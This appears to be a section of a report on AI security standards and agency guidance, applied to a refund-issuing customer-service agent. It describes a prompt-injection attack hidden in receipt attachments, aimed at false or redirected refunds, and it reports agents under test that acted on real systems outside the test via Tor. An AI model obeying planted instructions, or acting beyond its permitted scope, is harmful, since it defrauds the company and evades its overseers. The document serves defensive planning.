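Standards bodies and government security agencies give advice on questions that attack papers don't answer, such as who may switch off a compromised system. Their guidance is expert judgement. Security agencies investigate incidents they can't describe in public, so their recommendations may rest on evidence that outsiders can't see or check. For instance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), about intruders who use AI agents to attack ordinary networks. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents by November 2026, but the alert gives no details of any of them, as ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) points out.

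### The main documents and their legal force

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is the most formal of the current documents. It marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", so a company can check itself against each one. European standards bodies had to adopt it by 30 September 2026, but that deadline doesn't oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian standards body's entry for the standard lists no associated directive or regulation.

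US federal agencies generally choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, and NIST is preparing control overlays that each adapt the catalogue to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By October, only the overlay for predictive models had reached the stage of an annotated outline, in which NIST (2026) was still asking readers about the structure and level of detail.

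NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns attacks on machine learning systems. NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and three online sessions in April and May, but its project page, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

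The main advice on agents comes from six security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, including CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CISA (2026) announced their joint guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on 1 May. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the guide recommends never giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, a blog post from the security company Darktrace, describes NCSC guidance on deploying agents and argues that after approving an agent, a company also has to understand how it behaves in use. Darktrace sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

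NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though it may also apply to deployers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models.

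*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links the attack techniques in ATLAS to the controls in SP 800-53. For each threat, an assessor checks which controls address it in each of four parts of a system (environment, platform, model and data). The assessor may need to ask a different question about the same control for each part. For least privilege, one question might be who can replace the model, and another might be who can add documents. The MITRE team wrote SAFE-AI because NIST had no AI version of its control catalogue, a gap that the overlays should eventually fill. SAFE-AI predates several ATLAS entries on agents, such as Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, so an assessor has to add those by hand.

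| Document | Status in late 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final, adopted December 2025 | Voluntary, unless a contract or purchasing rule refers to it |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | None yet |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | None yet |
| Joint guide on agents (CISA and partners) | Final, May 2026 | Advice |
| Key practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Voluntary |
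| SAFE-AI (Kressel and colleagues) | Published April 2025 | MITRE's own view, not government policy |

The documents agree on most of what a deployer should do, but they aren't independent. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the ETSI standard builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA and on a British government code of practice. The standard also cites ATLAS's mitigations and an older edition of NIST's attack taxonomy. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence for the advice than agreement among teams that had each tested it.

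### Nine steps and the evidence for them

Taken together, the documents recommend nine steps. The second column shows how strongly ETSI words each one.

| Step | ETSI's wording | What to do in practice | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Shall | List every model, prompt, document source, tool and credential, with an owner for each | Opinion |
| Threat model | Shall | Write down who might attack and with what access; repeat when a setting changes | Catalogues show that the attacks exist; only opinion that writing them down helps |
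| Least privilege | Shall | Remove permissions the system does not need, and cap the rest | Proofs, experiments and field records |
| Supply-chain checks | Shall | Compare file hashes, refuse model files that can run code, and rerun tests on models from outside | Experiments and field records for the threat; less for the checks |
| Logging | Shall log; should analyse the logs | Record inputs, retrieved text and tool calls under one task ID | Field records |
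| Alert thresholds | No figures | Set them from staff capacity and the company's own traffic | Arithmetic and experiments |
| Testing | Shall, before deployment | Attack the whole system, with knowledge of its defences, and retest after changes | Experiments |
| Incident response | Shall | Decide in advance who may stop what, and rehearse it | Mostly opinion, with a few field records |
| Recovery | Shall have a plan; should be able to restore a known good state | Keep approved versions and time a restoration | Mostly opinion |

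Least privilege has the best support, including the fixed rule for mail to new addresses, the tests of Progent, and the Binance theft.

Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, recommends listing an AI system's "non-human identities", such as service accounts, API keys and tokens that let one system act for another. Such an inventory is worth keeping because staff can't revoke a credential they don't know about, though nobody seems to have measured whether companies that have one suffer fewer attacks.

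ETSI's examples of attacks to include in a threat model are poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (inferring training data from a model's answers). They don't include prompt injection, although the standard's introduction mentions it. A company whose agent reads email from strangers should start with prompt injection and treat the standard's examples as a minimum.

Supply-chain checks depend on what the supplier provides. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share, so that others can verify them. A matching hash doesn't rule out poisoning before the release. ETSI also requires companies to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. A deployer who rents a model has no file to check, but can run the same few hundred test requests every week and investigate if the answers change.

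### A support agent that can issue refunds

Suppose the marketplace from the earlier examples has a customer-service agent that reads messages and attachments, looks up orders and issues refunds. An attacker with an ordinary customer account hides instructions in an attached receipt, hoping the agent will refund an order that arrived safely or send the money to another card.

The company can remove the second possibility before it works on detection. Ordinary code in the refund tool can limit each order to one refund, paid to the original card and no larger than the purchase price. It can also hold any refund above $100 until a person approves it. The attacker can then get only small refunds on orders they placed.

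ETSI requires operators to log "system and user actions" but doesn't specify any fields. Judging by what investigators needed in the EchoLeak case, the log for each conversation should include:

- the account, the time and an ID that connects everything in the conversation;
- the versions of the model, the system prompt and the tool list;
- every text the agent read, including attachments and text invisible to a person, with its source;
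- every tool call, with the amount, the order and the card;
- the detector's score, the rule that allowed or held the refund, and the name of anyone who approved it;
- the full answer to the customer.

These records belong in a separate system where the agent cannot change them. They also contain customers' private messages, which is a reason to limit who can read them and how long the company keeps them. But the attackers in the Binance case infected the first computer in June and did not steal the money until October, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost its record of the first infection before the theft.

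| Event | Automatic response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to refund a different card | Refuse | Payments staff, the same day |
| The injection detector flags a conversation that leads to a refund | Hold the refund | Fraud reviewer, within a day |
| Several accounts send the same unusual text before asking for refunds | Hold those refunds | Security analyst, within an hour |
| Refunds in one hour reach three times the normal total | Suspend the tool | On-call engineer, at once |
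| The model, prompt or tool list changes outside a planned release | Suspend the tool | On-call engineer, at once |
| Log records stop arriving | Suspend the tool | On-call engineer, at once |

If refunds normally total $15,000 an hour, the hourly rule stops the tool at $45,000. Someone who kept the total just below that limit could still take almost $30,000 an hour, so the company also needs a daily limit.

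The engineer needs permission to keep the tool suspended without first finding a manager. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has urged organisations to authorise responses in advance. CISA was concerned with attacks carried out by AI agents, but the reasoning also applies to attacks on them, because both can move faster than people can approve a response. A false alarm does modest harm here. If the agent normally handles 10,000 refund requests a day, suspending the tool for four hours delays about 1,700 of them.

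A refund held for approval must stay held until somebody decides. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a weakness in systems that approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker can submit the request on a Friday evening, and a two-hour limit will expire before anyone returns on Monday.

### Setting a threshold from staff capacity

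None of these documents gives a threshold for the injection detector, but a company can calculate one from the number of alarms its staff can review:

highest false positive rate = (reviews per day − attacks caught per day) / harmless requests per day

Take the service from the first section, with one million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. If the detector catches 95 attacks and staff can review 200 alarms, there is room for 105 false ones:

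(200 − 95) / 999,900 ≈ 0.0105%

That is about one harmless request in 9,500. At ten minutes each, 200 reviews take about 33 hours, or about a full working day for four people. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, almost a hundred times too many.

The company can find the threshold by running the detector on a recent day's traffic and choosing the score that only about 200 requests exceed. It doesn't need to label the requests first, because nearly all are harmless. A sample of 10,000 requests would be too small because it should contain only about one false alarm, while a full day's million requests should contain about 105, give or take 20.

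The company then has to plant test attacks and count how many exceed the new threshold. A stricter threshold misses more attacks, so the number caught may be well below 95. If it were 40, the staff could review 160 false alarms, but 60 attacks a day would go undetected. Traffic also varies, and on a sale day with twice as many harmless requests and the same number of attacks, the original threshold would produce about 305 alarms, 105 more than the staff can review.

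It is easier to meet the limit if the detector runs only when a conversation leads to a refund. In the first section's version of this arrangement, 10,000 requests a day reached the payment step, 80 of them hostile, and the detector caught 76. The staff could then handle a false positive rate of

(200 − 76) / 9,920 = 1.25%

which is more than a hundred times as high. The detector that would have overwhelmed them on the full traffic raises 175 alarms a day at this step, so they can review them all. An attacker could try to fill the queue with suspicious-looking requests, but while the refunds stay on hold this would only delay customers, not release any money.

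### Containing an attack and recovering

Suppose an analyst notices that receipts from 12 accounts contain the same hidden sentence. The company could respond in this order:

1. Suspend the refund tool. The agent can go on answering questions while staff handle refunds by hand.
2. Save the conversations, the attachments, the tool calls, and the current model version and prompt, because later steps will change some of them.
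3. Revoke the credential that the tool uses with the payment system, and issue a new one. If the attacker has a copy of the old one, suspending the tool inside the agent won't stop them.
4. Quarantine the receipts, and search for the same text in other messages, help articles and anything the agent stores between conversations.
5. List every conversation in which the agent read the text, and stop any resulting refunds that the bank has not yet paid.
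6. Restore the last approved model version, prompt and tool list, and rebuild the agent's search index without the quarantined files.
7. Add a rule against the method the attacker used, and test it on a copy of the system before reopening the tool.

The seventh step is easy to forget because restoring a "known good state" seems to solve the problem. Restoring removes anything the attacker changed, but this attacker changed nothing in the model, so the approved version is the same one the receipt fooled. A new rule might check the courier's delivery record before the tool refunds a "missing" parcel.

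One failed replay of the attack is not enough to show that the new rule works. If the attack still succeeded 5% of the time, a single replay would fail 95% of the time. The company would need 59 failures in a row to be about 95% confident that the success rate was below 5%. It should also try rewordings of the attack.

Restoring a model is harder for a company that rents it, because the provider may have replaced the approved version. ETSI recommends that developers help operators cope with changes, for instance by offering versioned interfaces. Before signing a contract, a deployer should ask what help the provider offers and how long it keeps old versions.

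Recovering from poisoning is different because the fault may be in the model itself. The developer has to find the bad data and retrain without it, or go back to a version of the model trained before the data arrived. For public training data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the date of collection, which makes the bad data easier to find.

Few public records describe how organisations contain AI incidents. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes an incident from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing agents on simulated networks with internet access enabled. In 19 events across 122 attempts, agents acted on real systems outside the test. The institute's monitoring flagged unusual traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Within about an hour, staff had declared an incident, stopped every test and quarantined the affected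 machines. By the afternoon, they had disabled access to the models throughout the organisation.

This supports stopping first and investigating later. An ordinary network monitor raised the alarm. But the hour is counted from the alarm, not from the first action outside the test. The institute is also a specialist organisation that could stop its tests without turning customers away, whereas a shop has to weigh the cost of stopping. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost.

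Companies can practise with invented incidents. IQT (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs such exercises for AI failures. Self-assessment is easier but less informative. Poireault (2026), in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, describes a free tool that lets teams rate their own controls, including recovery, from zero to five. The tool doesn't verify the answers, so a team that gives itself a five for recovery should still test how long a restoration takes.

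### Where the advice conflicts or stays vague

The documents differ on whether this agent should have a refund tool at all. ETSI allows any permission that the system's function requires, provided the company assesses the risk, and a refund agent has to issue refunds. The joint guide from CISA and its partners limits agents to low-risk tasks. It also recommends "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. A tool that can send any amount to any card would not meet the joint guide's recommendations, but one that returns up to $100 to the original card probably would, so the limits in the example are a reasonable way to satisfy both documents.

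ETSI also requires companies to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If this is taken literally, no company that uses a language model could comply, given how many defences have failed against adaptive attackers. ETSI acknowledges in a later provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) argues that only statistical assurance is possible, because prompt injection exploits the way a language model is meant to work. This is an opinion piece, but the experiments support its claim for defences that try to keep the model from being fooled.

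The guidance also differs on what counts as an incident. The key practices define a "control incident" as one in which the agent acted without instructions from its operator or an attacker, so a footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. ETSI requires incident plans to cover attacks. The distinction is useful for research, but an engineer who has just seen $45,000 in refunds can't know whether a customer tricked the agent or it malfunctioned. One plan should cover both cases, since the first steps are the same.

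Following the ETSI standard can also slow recovery from an incident. Operators must tell users before updating a model, and the standard has no exception for emergencies. A company could address this by stating in its terms of service that it may go back to an earlier version during an incident.

More often, the guidance is too general to conflict with anything. ETSI requires an incident plan and logs, but it doesn't require a time limit for stopping a system or a set period for keeping the logs. Japan AISI's summary of its work on AI incident response states that it doesn't offer a list of best practices. Some of this generality is unavoidable, as with ATLAS's mitigations, but a worked example with invented figures would show a small company how to begin without binding anyone.

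Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty tried to measure such gaps by scoring 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The frameworks were weakest on data leakage and non-determinism, meaning that an agent may behave differently when given the same input again. OWASP's guidance for agents ranked first with 65.3% coverage, but that figure probably overstates how much it covers. The scores seem to run from 1 to 3, so a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. On that scale, 65.3% is a score of 1.96, just under the 2 that the team expected as a minimum.

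The threat list is also a weak basis for a ranking. The team started with about 1,700 candidates produced with generative AI, and one certified professional did the first review. Each threat counts equally, no matter how rarely anyone attempts it. The scores are more useful for finding subjects that a framework leaves out than for choosing the best framework.

### Detection, forensics and victims

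Some critics argue that official guidance concentrates on preventing incidents and neglects what follows. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event on AI incidents, Kyriakos Lambros of the security vendor Zenity argues that the usual stages of incident response still apply to agents, but each has a weak point. Signs of an attack may appear only in the model's reasoning. Cutting off part of the network may not contain the attack, so responders have to limit what the agent is authorized to do. Recovery has to produce evidence for those who oversee the system. Investigators can't reconstruct events unless the company recorded the right conditions beforehand.

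Zenity has a business reason to stress these gaps, but the last point follows from how agents work. If the refund agent behaves differently each time, investigators can't find out what happened by running the conversation again, so they need the original record.

The criticism about detection is fair to SAFE-AI, because Kressel and colleagues leave monitoring to existing NIST publications. They add guidance for three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process (preparing, selecting controls and assessing them). The criticism is less fair to the key practices. Two of the ten cover detection, including one on checking and securing the monitors, and a third covers collecting and analysing evidence.

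In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes appears to mean the same key practices. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report an incident. But the practices are written for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. A company that finds someone else's agent in its network has different problems, such as identifying the agent's owner and getting logs that only the owner has.

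Other documents fill part of this gap. Companies can use a SANS self-check to see whether their incident plan covers a breach by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. They also check whether they could prove that their files were untouched, or only that they had found no evidence of tampering. CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries published a nine-page guide in September 2026 on how service providers should communicate with customers during an incident, according to SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms*.

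ETSI recommends that developers and operators help "affected entities" contain an incident, but defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the definition also mentions people who don't necessarily interact with the system. Read literally, it would exclude a customer whose account an attacker used to obtain a refund.

ETSI also recommends agreeing on this help in contracts with users, but that leaves out victims who have no contract with the operator. For them, the marketplace can at least publish an address for reports, have someone check it at night, and decide in advance which log records it would give to an outsider who could show that its agent had harmed them.
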